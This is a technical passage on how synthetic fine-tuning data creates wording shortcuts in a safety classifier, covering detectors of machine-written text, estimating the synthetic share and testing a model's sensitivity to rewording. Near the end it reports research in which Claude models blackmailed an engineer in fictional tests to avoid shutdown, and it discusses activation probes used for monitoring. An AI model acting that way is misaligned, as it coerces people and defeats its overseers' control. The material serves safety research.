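A word can predict the label because it is relevant to the right answer. A request that mentions a nerve agent is more likely to deserve a refusal than one that mentions a router, and a model should learn that. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports average validation scores across categories of harm of 0.868 for a word-count classifier and 0.911 for a fine-tuned language model. It attributes this result to the task depending largely on vocabulary. On data from another source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496 respectively, so much of what each classifier had learned didn't carry over to the new data.

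The developer should therefore treat a predictive feature as a candidate for review. One check is to change the feature and see whether the right answer changes. Turning "How do I reset the password on my home router?" into "Tell me how to reset the password on my home router" leaves the right answer the same, so sentence form shouldn't matter. Replacing "my home router" with "my neighbour's router" may change it. The developer can also check whether the feature predicts the label in human-written examples. The name of a nerve agent probably would, but sentence form doesn't. This second check is less reliable because human-written examples can also contain wording that gives away the label, as they do in SNLI.

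Even a legitimate cue can become a shortcut if the model relies on it too heavily. For example, a model that refuses every request containing "poison" would refuse to help a parent whose child has swallowed poison. Tasawong and colleagues (2025) found that existing safety classifiers often depended on particular keywords and did much worse when the keywords shifted.

A model may also ignore a pattern that a weak classifier can detect. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined GooseReason-0.7M, 700,000 multiple-choice questions in which the correct option comes from a real document and a model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier using five surface statistics told the two kinds of option apart only slightly better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random option of one kind above a random option of the other, was 0.562, compared with 0.5 for guessing.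 Xin then trained one copy of a small Qwen3 model on the original questions and another on a version with every option reworded or restyled. To test both models, Xin restored one wrong option in altered questions to its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so there was no sign that the first had learned to use the pattern.

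This is weak evidence that such patterns are harmless. The restored option was itself written by a model, so it may not have looked any more human than the reworded correct answer. Xin trained each copy once, for 60 steps. The two models scored 28% and 30% on the original questions, where guessing would give 25%, and below 25% on the altered ones. They had learned too little for these scores to be a guide to what longer training would do.

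## Telling machine-written examples from human ones

Sentence form predicts the label for 90% of the running example's synthetic requests but only 50% of its human ones. A developer can make that comparison only by knowing which requests a model wrote. Records from the generation pipeline are the best source of this information, but a dataset that someone bought, merged or inherited from another team may have none. Without them, the developer has to infer each request's origin from its text.

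Models trained on largely synthetic sets can do nearly as well as models trained on human data, so an example that a detector flags as machine-written deserves a closer look, not automatic deletion. Sometimes the earlier checks for repetition make a detector unnecessary. People seldom write the same request in 20 slightly different ways, so a large paraphrase cluster is good evidence that a model wrote its members.

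### How detectors work

Likelihood-based detectors need no training examples. The simplest ones average the log-probability that a language model gives to each token in a text. Machine-written text tends to score higher, because models mostly choose words that are probable in context. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how much the text's probability drops. The drop tends to be larger for machine-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) explains that Fast-DetectGPT gets the same information from a single pass through the model.

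A simple probability score can miss machine-written text when the subject is unusual. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) repeats a known example, in which a model writes about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those words rarely occur together, so the text looks improbable. Binoculars corrects for this with two language models. It takes the average negative log-probability that the first model gives to the actual tokens and divides it by the average that the second model gives to the tokens the first model predicts. A low ratio suggests machine-written text. An unusual subject should raise both averages, so the ratio changes little.

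Trained classifiers learn from texts labeled as human- or machine-written. Most are small language models such as BERT with an added output layer. They can use any feature that separates the two groups in their training data, including features that don't separate them in other texts.

A watermark must be added while the text is being generated. In the green-list scheme, the generator uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to mark part of its vocabulary as green at each step, then favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, about half the tokens in a human text should be green. Ten tokens of human text would include eight or more green ones about 5% of the time, but 200 tokens would almost never include 160 or more. A developer can therefore calculate the false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged)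 in advance, although detection depends on length, as *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) points out. The method can't be used on a dataset if the generator added no watermark or the key is unavailable.

### Short texts

Most requests in the running example are around ten words long, far shorter than the passages researchers usually use to test detectors. Janga and Zhan tested three likelihood-based detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. The human text came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and the machine-written text came from two open models. The table gives the share of machine-written passages that each detector caught when set to flag about 5% of human passages of the same length.

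| Length in tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At ten tokens, the two simpler detectors were no better than chance, since flagging 5% of passages at random would catch 5% of the machine-written ones. Each token adds a little evidence, and a detector needs enough tokens for the noise to average out. The required length grows with the inverse square of the gap between typical human and machine scores, so halving the gap quadruples the length. Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine-written text.

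A threshold chosen on long texts can also go badly wrong on short ones. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so more human texts land beyond the threshold by chance. If a threshold flags a share α of human texts at length *n*₀, and the average human score doesn't depend on length, the share it flags at length *n* is

1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% rate set at 200 tokens, the formula predicts 36% at ten tokens. The measured rate for Binoculars was 29.4%. The log-likelihood detector had the opposite problem. Tokens are harder to predict with little context before them, so short texts of both kinds look more human, and the same procedure flagged only 1% of human passages.

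Default thresholds are no safer. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that with a threshold of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23% of human texts in a standard benchmark as machine-written, and another detector, LLMDet, flagged 96%. A developer should set the threshold using human texts of the same kind and length as the examples under review. If the detector still catches too few machine-written texts at that length, Janga and Zhan recommend returning no verdict.

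Other tests also found large errors on short texts, though not for every detector. Shill and Nandi set nine detectors to flag 1% of full-length human texts, then shortened the texts. At 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, and RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 61% of human texts. Binoculars stayed stable, unlike in Janga and Zhan's tests, possibly because the two studies used different generators. Even 50 words is about five times the length of a typical request in the running example.

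Thorat and Caines's test is closer to how developers make fine-tuning sets, because they gave each generating model one or more human texts to imitate. Eight of the nine existing detectors they tried couldn't catch half of the machine-written tweets without flagging more than 5% of the human ones. Binoculars failed in the same way on product reviews but did well on news articles.

### Paraphrases and unfamiliar generators

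Shill and Nandi also ran texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model. With detectors set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, Binoculars caught 74% of the original machine texts and 68% of the paraphrased ones. The detection rate fell from 69% to 59% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 21% to 6% for the log-likelihood detector.

Shill and Nandi's results for paraphrased human text may matter more here. Binoculars flagged 14% of these texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. They count these flags as errors because people wrote the originals, but in a fine-tuning audit the flags would be correct, because a model's rewording of a human seed is a synthetic example. If people wrote the 400 seeds in the running example, all 8,000 synthetic requests would be rewordings of human text, and detection rates of 14% to 20% would be poor. These rates are only a rough guide, because newer models may leave different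 traces from DIPPER's.

Detection accuracy also varies greatly with the model that wrote the text. In the same study, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but scored 0.430, worse than guessing, on texts from an older model called MPT. Trained classifiers have similar gaps. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), a classifier trained on ChatGPT essays had an AUROC above 0.99 for three generators that weren't in its training data, but only 0.52 for a later ChatGPT version and 0.55 for Claude. A developer who doesn't know which model wrote a text can't tell whether a detector will work on it.

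### Judging a single request

Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic requests and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In the running example, it would flag 7,200 synthetic requests and 100 human ones, so nearly 99% of its flags would be right. But 800 of the 2,700 unflagged requests would also be synthetic. In a set of the same size that was only 10% synthetic, the same detector would flag 900 synthetic requests and 450 human ones, so a third of its flags would be wrong. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how much of the set is synthetic, which the developer may not know.

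Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a result like "98% AI-generated" could mean either the probability that a model wrote the text or the fraction of the text that looks machine-written. Schnell also recounts an earlier test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. A developer who deleted every flagged request could therefore remove much of what non-native speakers had written.

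Even so, imperfect flags can help show where a pattern comes from. If the 90% detector's errors were unrelated to sentence form or label, the rule of answering questions and refusing commands would fit 89% of the flagged requests and 62% of the unflagged ones. That gap points clearly to the synthetic part. With a detector that caught only 10.5% of synthetic requests, as Binoculars did at ten tokens, the figures would be 86% and 82%, and the developer would learn very little.

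### Estimating the synthetic share

A developer can estimate what share of a set is synthetic without knowing which requests are. Let *s* be the synthetic share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of requests flagged, *p*, is made up of correct and incorrect flags:

*p* = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the running example, *p* is 0.73, *d* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.05. The estimate is (0.73 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 0.80, which is the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which applies the formula to a different kind of classifier, credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

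The estimate is only as precise as its inputs. If the developer measured each error rate on 100 texts, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data and the error rates at random and recalculating the estimate each time, which gives a range. The formula can return a negative share when the detector flags fewer items than expected from its false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes.

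Small errors distort the estimate much more when the detector is weak, because the formula divides by the gap between *d* and *f*. With the 90% detector, overstating the detection rate by one point would lower the estimate from 80% to 79%. With a detection rate of 10.5%, the same mistake would lower it to 68%.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method that estimates the share of machine-written text in a whole collection rather than classifying each text. The method was developed for peer reviews. It starts with reviews known to be human, and a model writes a second collection from the instructions the human reviewers received. The method estimates how often each word occurs in each collection, then finds the mixture of human and machine text that makes the words in the target collection most probable. A final check uses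 mixtures with a known share of machine text. Because the method pools evidence across many texts, it may suit short requests better than judging each one. The two reference collections should cover the same topics as the target set, or a difference in subject could look like a difference in authorship.

### When the error rates come from other text

The formula assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates on the target set as on the texts used to measure them. Suppose the developer measured the rates on long articles, where the detector flagged 90% of synthetic texts and 5% of human ones, but it flags only 60% of the running example's short synthetic requests. It would flag 4,900 requests, and the formula would give a synthetic share of 52% instead of 80%.

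Estimates of the synthetic share can also be too high. At 200 tokens, Janga and Zhan's Binoculars threshold caught 59% of machine-written passages and flagged 7% of human ones. At ten tokens, it flagged 29% of human passages. A developer who used the 200-token rates to estimate the synthetic share of a set of ten-token human requests would get 43% instead of zero.

Error rates also depend on the type of text, so matching only the length isn't enough. A single log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages wrongly flagged 13.2% of human text from Wikipedia but 0.8% of human news text. One of Thorat and Caines's classifiers wrongly flagged 0.09% of human student essays in their test set and 91% in a different collection of student essays. With the error rates from the test set, the formula would estimate that 93% of the second collection was machine-written, when the true share was 56%.

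A developer can measure a detector's false-positive rate by running it on similar human texts written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with old application essays, but couldn't measure how many machine-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used a model. The developer of a fine-tuning set can roughly estimate the detection rate by having several models likely to have generated the examples reword human requests, then running the detector on the results.

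Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) took this approach much further in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. From a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 onwards, they estimated that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Their statistical model let detection rates vary by detector and language, and let false-positive rates also vary by domain type and text length. They used pages from before 2022 as a check, since almost none should contain machine-written text. The raw flag rate for those years was well above the corrected estimate. Binoculars caught only 15% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only for English pages.

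### Comparing a whole set with clean text

Another option is to score the set as a whole. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, designed a score for collections of unknown origin that needs no synthetic examples and no access to the generator. It combines three statistics:

- Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. It should be lower in synthetic text.
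- The tail of the word-sequence distribution is how steeply frequency falls from common sequences to rare ones. The fall should be steeper in synthetic text, which has fewer rare sequences.
- Disagreement between models is how much the average log-probability of a document varies across three small language models. It should be lower in synthetic text.

The program calculates these for each document, averages them over the collection and compares the result with a reference sample of text that predates widespread use of language models. With one statistic, the comparison would be the number of standard deviations from the reference average. With three, SynthSentry uses the Mahalanobis distance:

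*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* holds the three statistics for the collection, *μ* holds their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how much they vary, separately and together. Using Σ keeps the score from counting the same difference twice when two statistics usually change together.

All the tests were very small. In the first, Myakala and colleagues mixed clean sentences with repetitive templates they had written by hand, producing 36 collections of 20 documents. The combined score rose with the synthetic share, with a rank correlation of 0.930, but lexical diversity alone did slightly better, at 0.969. Lexical diversity detected the templates easily because they repeated words so heavily. It would be very hard to use on the running example, because a ten-word request rarely repeats a word and so has a diversity close to 1 whether a person or a machine wrote it.

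The second test used text from four small language models, with 12 generated and 12 clean documents for each. Myakala and colleagues removed the generator's model family from the three scoring models to check whether the score worked on unfamiliar generators.

| Generator | AUROC with its family among the scoring models | AUROC with its family removed |
|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
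| pythia-70m | 0.972 | 0.892 |
| opt-125m | 0.927 | 0.958 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 0.934 | 0.934 |

SmolLM2's family was never among the scoring models, so its result couldn't change. The other results changed no more than they vary between repeated runs. The score separated machine-written text from human text fairly well, but the largest generator had only 135 million parameters, and the result may not hold for the far more capable models that developers use now.

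The threshold needed as much care as the score. Myakala and colleagues first set it from the scores of the same 15 clean documents they had used to fit the reference, aiming to flag 5% of clean text. That threshold flagged 21.1% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. Fifteen scores are too few to locate the top 5%, and documents used to fit the average tend to lie closer to it than new ones do. When they instead resampled a separate pool of 100 clean documents, they flagged between 4.4% and 6.7% of clean text for all six types they tested. The legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents came from templates, so real ones might vary more.

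Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing the most suspicious text would improve a model. They mixed statements of eight invented facts into a collection that was about 70% synthetic, removed increasing shares of it, and fine-tuned distilgpt2 on the rest. With nothing removed, the models recalled seven or all eight facts, although the researchers had expected the synthetic text to interfere with learning them. Recall stayed the same until 60% of the collection was gone. At 75%, the filter had removed nearly all the synthetic text and had begun deleting the facts, and recall fell to five or six.

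Training on the full collection caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the filter had no lost accuracy to recover. This is weak evidence that synthetic text is harmless, because the collection had only 37 pieces and the training method repeated the facts so often that the model could memorise them despite the synthetic text. The risk of removing too much is easier to believe, because once a filter has removed all the synthetic examples, any further deletions must be human ones.

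### Inferring synthetic training data from a finished model

Sometimes a developer has a fine-tuned model but not its training set. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, tested whether the model's behaviour can reveal that it trained on synthetic data. For a classifier, their basic method works like this:

1. Collect real examples of the same task and have language models generate synthetic ones.
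2. Train ten reference classifiers on real data only and ten on data that is partly or wholly synthetic.
3. Give every reference classifier 200 synthetic texts and record its average confidence in the correct labels.
4. Find the confidence level that best separates the two groups, and check which side the target model falls on.

Classifiers trained on synthetic data tended to be more confident about synthetic texts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a model asked to write an example of a label produces text with very typical features of that label. The method may therefore detect the kind of link between wording and label that can become a shortcut, although the researchers didn't test for shortcuts.

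An auditor with full access to the target model's weights can optimise the inputs to make the difference clearer. Wu and colleagues also audited models that summarise articles, expecting those trained on synthetic summaries to produce summaries less like human ones. They trained an image classifier for charts that plot a dataset's texts as points. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5.

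| What the auditor examined | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | Outputs only | 0.868 |
| Text classifiers | Full access to weights | 0.944 |
| Summarisation models | Outputs only | 0.880 |
| Charts of a dataset | The image | 0.966 |

The averages cover models trained wholly on synthetic data, models trained on mixtures with as little as 10%, and models whose synthetic data came from several generators. Accuracy was lower for the last group. With full access, accuracy on classifiers was 0.989 when all the data came from one generator and 0.892 when it came from a mixture of four. With real test texts, accuracy was 0.932 for classifiers trained only on synthetic data but dropped to 0.675 when the training data was mixed. With synthetic test texts, accuracy barely dropped.

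The main cost is training the reference models, which came to less than $2 for 20 small classifiers. Wu and colleagues audited versions of BERT and DistilBERT that sorted film reviews, news and spam. They expect the method to carry over to large language models, but didn't test any because training enough reference copies would have been impractical. An assistant like the one in the running example writes open-ended replies, and its pre-training data may have included plenty of machine-written text, so a difference caused by fine-tuning data could be much harder to isolate.

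Disclosure would often be simpler. Wu and colleagues cite California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, including the use of synthetic data. They also cite guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on documenting how synthetic data was made. Neither a disclosure nor a successful audit would show whether the model depends on repeated wording.

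## Testing whether a trained model depends on wording

A developer can test whether a fine-tuned model depends on wording by giving it the same request in several wordings and checking whether its answer changes. The test requests must be new to the model, and if certain wordings usually go with certain answers in the training set, some requests must not follow that pattern.

### Splitting the data by cluster

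The developer should set test requests aside before training and, as with the word-count classifier, keep each paraphrase cluster entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model could answer a test request correctly by remembering rewordings of it from training.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) describes a leak of this kind. A classifier trained on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while reading text, had suspiciously near-perfect scores. Some activation records were identical or nearly so, and random splitting had put copies in both the training and test sets. Zolfaghari could rule out the leak as the main cause only by keeping each group of duplicates in one set, after which the scores were still 0.99 to 1.00.

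In the running example, holding out a fifth of the clusters and a fifth of the human requests gives 1,600 synthetic test requests and 400 human ones. This removes the leak, but a model could still score about 82% with the shortcut of answering every question and refusing every command, because the held-out requests follow the same pattern as the rest. The test set would include 80 harmless synthetic commands that break this pattern, but they would come from only four seeds. The 100 harmless commands that people wrote are much better evidence because each has its own topic.

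### Writing the test requests

A better test removes the link between form and label. The developer could take 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests from the held-out human part and write each one as both a question and a command, in several wordings. A model that relies on content should do equally well on both forms.

A person or a different model should write these rewordings. The model that wrote the training set would tend to repeat its usual phrasings, and in the running example it never turned a question into a command. *RoParQ* (Minjoon Choi, 2025), which tests whether models answer reworded multiple-choice questions consistently, had two models from different companies each reword every question. It presented each version with the answer options in eight different orders, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of wording.

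The next step is to check that the rewordings mean the same thing, since a changed meaning can justify a changed answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, checked all their prompt templates by hand and dropped those that changed the type of task. Jaekeol Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, had GPT-5.5 draft the rewordings, then screened and revised them by hand. Choi also finalized the list before testing any model. Dropping awkward wordings after seeing the results can make a model look more robust than it is.

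Choosing requests by how a model answers them causes a similar problem. RoParQ includes only questions that Llama-3.1-8B reliably answered correctly in just one or two of their three versions. This makes the test demanding, but it overstates how inconsistent models are on ordinary questions and probably makes Llama-3.1-8B look worse relative to other models.

The test also needs pairs that keep most of the wording but change the meaning, such as the requests about "my home router" and "my neighbour's router". Another pair might be "Tell me how to hide the cables in my guest bathroom" and the same sentence with "camera" in place of "cables". A model that refuses everything would fail these pairs. Nonsense prompts like those of Shaib and colleagues are less useful for this test because they have no right answer.

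### Average, worst case and spread

The developer should run the same requests, in the same wordings and with the same settings, on the model before and after fine-tuning. The report should give the average score, the score under the worst wording, and the spread between wordings. Choi measures spread as instruction sensitivity, the standard deviation of a model's scores across *K* wordings of the same instruction:

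*S* = standard deviation of *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₖ

where each *M* is the model's score on the whole test under one wording. The effect of fine-tuning is *S* after training minus *S* before it, so a negative number means that the scores have become more consistent.

This measure can miss exactly the shortcut in the running example. Suppose a fine-tuned model gave these invented results.

| Requests | Correct as questions | Correct as commands |
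|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless | 98% | 80% |
| 100 harmful | 78% | 96% |
| All 200 | 88% | 88% |

The overall score is 88% for both forms, so *S* is zero. But the model scores 18 percentage points lower on harmless requests when they are phrased as commands, and 18 points lower on harmful requests when they are phrased as questions. These gaps cancel in the overall score because the form rule helps with one label as much as it hurts with the other. The developer should therefore calculate the spread separately for each label. With 100 requests per label, an 18-point gap has a standard error of about 4 if nearly all the changed answers go in the same direction, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the original model already did 5 points worse on harmless commands than on harmless questions, fine-tuning added only 13.

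Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, shows that averages hide much of the sensitivity in real tests as well. It compares two gaps between the best and worst wording. One uses each wording's average over all examples. The other finds the gap for each example and then averages those gaps. In the table, the first gap is zero and the second is at least 18 points. The share of sensitivity that the averages hide is

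1 − (gap between averages) / (average gap per example)

In the thesis's tests of four models, this share averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on some tasks. The best wording for one example was often not the best for another, so finding a single good prompt wouldn't have solved the problem.

When variability is measured separately for each example, a request that the model gets wrong in every wording looks perfectly stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports variability only for examples that the model gets right in at least one wording. This restriction can distort comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. If the model solves a request in none of ten wordings before fine-tuning and in one afterwards, it has improved, but the request, previously excluded, now counts as unstable.

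Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions, so measuring only one can mislead. Minjoon Choi fine-tuned three models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent, with the average standard deviation across the three versions falling from about 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, but it became slightly less consistent.

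### Fine-tuning with one fixed instruction

Jaekeol Choi's main experiment tested what happens when every training example has the same instruction. The models had to judge whether a passage answers a search query and reply "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". The 10,000 training examples paired each of 5,000 queries from MS MARCO, a search dataset, with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. Choi fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 that could already follow instructions.

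Choi trained one set of models with a short instruction to judge whether the passage answers the query, and another with a detailed instruction that added a strict definition of relevance. Choi then tested all the models with ten wordings, none identical to a training instruction. For each test query, the model ranked 100 passages by how much more likely it was to output "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, measures the quality of the top ten results, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Scores after training are averages over three runs.

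| Model | Training instruction | Average score | Score under the worst wording | Instruction sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 0.374 | 0.200 | 0.0905 |
| | Short | 0.524 | 0.480 | 0.0265 |
| | Detailed | 0.501 | 0.455 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.638 | 0.568 | 0.0332 |
| | Short | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.0143 |
| | Detailed | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.0126 |
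| | Short | 0.740 | 0.727 | 0.0086 |
| | Detailed | 0.729 | 0.690 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning cut sensitivity by 67% to 71% in the smallest model and by 54% to 57% in the middle one. Scores under the worst wording improved especially for the smallest model, more than doubling.

The largest model was much less sensitive to begin with, and its results were less clear. Sensitivity fell by 31% with the short instruction and rose by 50% with the detailed one, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two instructions was more reliable, at 0.0103 (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and had the same sign in all three runs. This could matter to a developer because training with the detailed instruction raised the 8B model's average score by about 0.02 but left its score under the worst wording almost unchanged.

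A third instruction, also stricter than the short one, gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. One possible reason is that the stricter instructions aren't quite paraphrases of the test wordings. They tell the model to reject passages that only touch on the topic, and a model trained with that definition may behave less predictably without it. Choi doesn't establish the cause, because the instructions differ in length as well as strictness. Gemma-2-9B, however, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral-7B showed none.

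### How the scoring method can change the conclusion

Choi repeated the test with Qwen3-8B on a second task, judging whether a product matches a shopping query. This time Choi got answers in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote its reply and a program read the label from it. In forced choice, the program chose whichever of the two labels had the higher probability. The two training instructions for this task were numbers 1 and 10 of the ten test wordings.

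| Measure | Before training | Trained with wording 1 | Trained with wording 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free generation | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 65.5% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Sensitivity, free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Sensitivity, forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training improved accuracy under both scoring methods. Measured sensitivity to wording rose under free generation, but under forced choice it fell slightly in one case and barely changed in the other. Badly formatted replies can't explain the disagreement, since 99.8% of the free replies contained a valid label. But the differences in sensitivity are small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for this task, so some of the disagreement may be noise. A developer should use one scoring method throughout, preferably the one closest to how people will use the model, which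 for an assistant is free generation.

The same experiment suggests that the model specialised in its training wording. In free generation, the model trained with wording 1 gained 5.5 percentage points under that wording but an average of only 1.1 under the other nine. Testing only with wording 1 would have greatly overstated the gain under the others.

### Why uniform wording didn't do more harm

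Uniform wording does not always make models less robust. In Choi's experiment, the ten thousand examples all had the same instruction, yet sensitivity fell sharply in the two smaller models.

The result doesn't show that the running example is safe, because Choi didn't test what happens when sentence form correlates with the answer. Choi's instruction was the same for relevant and irrelevant passages, so the model couldn't use it as a shortcut to predict the label. It was like putting one fixed sentence in front of all 10,000 requests in the running example. The text that did determine the label varied, with 5,000 different queries, and Choi didn't reword the queries or passages at test time.

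*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean. Every training prompt followed one template, beginning "Generate exactly ONE random number". They then tested four versions of the prompt: the original, one with the parameters in JSON, a structured data format, one with an irrelevant sentence about the weather at the start, and one phrased as a polite question.

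Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. All 12 models had lower error on their worst version after training than on their best version before it. Qwen3-14B's error ranged from 2.96 to 4.50 across versions before training, and from 0.33 to 0.36 after it. The training template couldn't become a shortcut here either, because the correct output depended on the distribution and its parameters.

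The rewordings were fairly mild, since two of the three changed versions kept the original instruction words. Smaller models also remained sensitive to wording. One version of Qwen3-1.7B had an error of 1.10 with the JSON prompt and 0.53 to 0.73 with the others. The spread between its highest and lowest errors had fallen from 1.76 to 0.57, but its average error had fallen proportionally more, so the spread rose from 19% of the average to 75%. A developer who reports only the absolute spread could mistake a general improvement for reduced dependence on wording.

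Sadrieh and Štefánik found that models were much more sensitive to wording on tasks that weren't in the training set. They fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Training with one template per dataset raised Llama-3.2-1B's average ROUGE-L score from 0.051 to 0.479, but its score was 0.210 with the worst template and 0.419 higher with the best. The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance across the training methods they compared, including training on many templates.

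These results are compatible with Choi's. Choi tested the models on the task they were trained on, and that training may have made the exact instruction matter less. Sadrieh and Štefánik's templates also varied in structure as well as wording. When each dataset has its own template, a model can learn to use the template as a clue to the task, as in the experiment by Shaib and colleagues. A developer whose users will make requests unlike the training examples should expect more sensitivity to wording than Choi found.

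### Rewording as a test of internal probes

Some developers monitor a model's activations as well as its replies. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from an associated direction in the activations. These probes can also depend on wording, so they need the same tests.

Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probe separated them almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model. On questions from the multi-subject test MMLU, its AUROC was above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the fifth.

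Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing, for every model and every kind of rewording. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends largely on the surface phrasing of the questions.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result. A direction tied to the phrasing of TruthfulQA questions should also fail on MMLU's chemistry and history questions, but it worked on them. A technical problem may explain the drop. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the fine-tuned copies in the rewording test may have had different training settings. In a separate check, a probe could almost perfectly distinguish two copies trained on random subsets of the data, so fine-tuning leaves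 traces unrelated to whether the answers are true. A direction learned from one pair of copies might therefore fail on another pair, whatever the wording. Running the original questions through the copies used in the rewording test would have distinguished between the two explanations. Until someone does that, the result is a good reason to test probes on reworded text but weak evidence that wording caused the drop.

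### Testing beyond requests that resemble the training data

Even careful rewordings can stay too close to the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Anthropic's safety training. Earlier tests put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the replies in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those replies.

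The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training replies also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

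A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave advice, reduced misbehaviour on the test by about as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had 85 million tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader assessment. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using data less similar to the test, because a model had carefully rewritten the replies in the advice data. Without that final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The finding that test-like training failed to improve the audits doesn't depend on this comparison.

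Kutasov and colleagues studied behaviour in whole scenarios, not the wording of single requests, but the same risk applies to wording. Suppose a developer finds that a model mishandles harmless commands, adds hundreds of them to the training set, and then tests the model on more commands from the same generator. The score could rise because the model has learned that generator's harmless commands. A final test should use requests that had no part in building or repairing the training set, such as real user requests, and people should decide which ones the model should answer.

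## Repairing the set: removing, rebalancing and varying the wording

The synthetic part of the running example has two faults. Its 8,000 requests come from only 400 seeds, and their sentence form usually correlates with their label. Repairing one fault can leave most of the other in place, because deleting rewordings mainly reduces the repetition, while changing their sentence form breaks the link with the label.

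### What each remedy changes

The table shows the size of the set after each remedy and the share of requests that fit the rule of answering questions and refusing commands. Where some requests have more weight than others in training, the share uses the same weights.

| Remedy | Requests left | Fit the form rule |
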